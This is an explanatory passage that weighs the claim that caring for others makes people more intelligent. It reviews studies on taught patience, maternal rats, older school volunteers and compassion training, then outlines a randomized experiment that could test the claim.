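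Teaching can make children more patient without making them more intelligent. In 2018 Sule Alan and Seda Ertac reported that Turkish schoolchildren made more patient choices after lessons on imagining their future selves, and that the effect lasted almost three years. Intelligence probably contributes to patience, but the size of its own effect is unknown.

### Does caring make individuals more intelligent?

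Doctor and colleagues' boldest claim is that taking on the troubles of others "necessarily" increases an individual's intelligence. No training experiment or long-term study seems to have tested this directly, by widening people's concern and then measuring their general intelligence, though three experiments come close.

In 1999 Craig Kinsley and colleagues reported that mother rats were better than females without young at learning where to find food in a maze. Females that had never given birth also did better after being given foster pups, so pregnancy can't explain the whole effect. This is an example of an animal getting better at a task after it began caring for others. But mothers need this skill to feed their young, so the improvement may be a specific adaptation to motherhood.

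In a Baltimore trial described in 2008, Michelle Carlson and colleagues randomly assigned 149 older adults either to help in primary schools for 15 hours a week or to join a waiting list. The volunteers tended to improve in memory and executive function, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. Those who had started with poor executive function improved most. However, volunteers also had to get out of the house, learn new tasks and work in a team, any of which could have helped.

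In the third experiment, reported in 2020 by Fynn-Mathis Trautwein and colleagues, most of the 332 participants spent three months at a time practising attention, compassion or understanding other people's thoughts. Compassion increased most after the compassion training, while attention improved most consistently after the attention training. These results suggest that people mostly get better at what they practise. If wider care improved thinking in general, compassion training should have had broader benefits, though the study didn't include a full intelligence test.

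To test the claim directly, researchers could randomly assign volunteers either to help distant strangers or to do equally demanding work that benefits nobody in particular. They would measure moral expansiveness and fluid intelligence before the work and again a year later. The claim would gain support if the group that helped strangers widened its concern and its intelligence scores rose more than the other group's.
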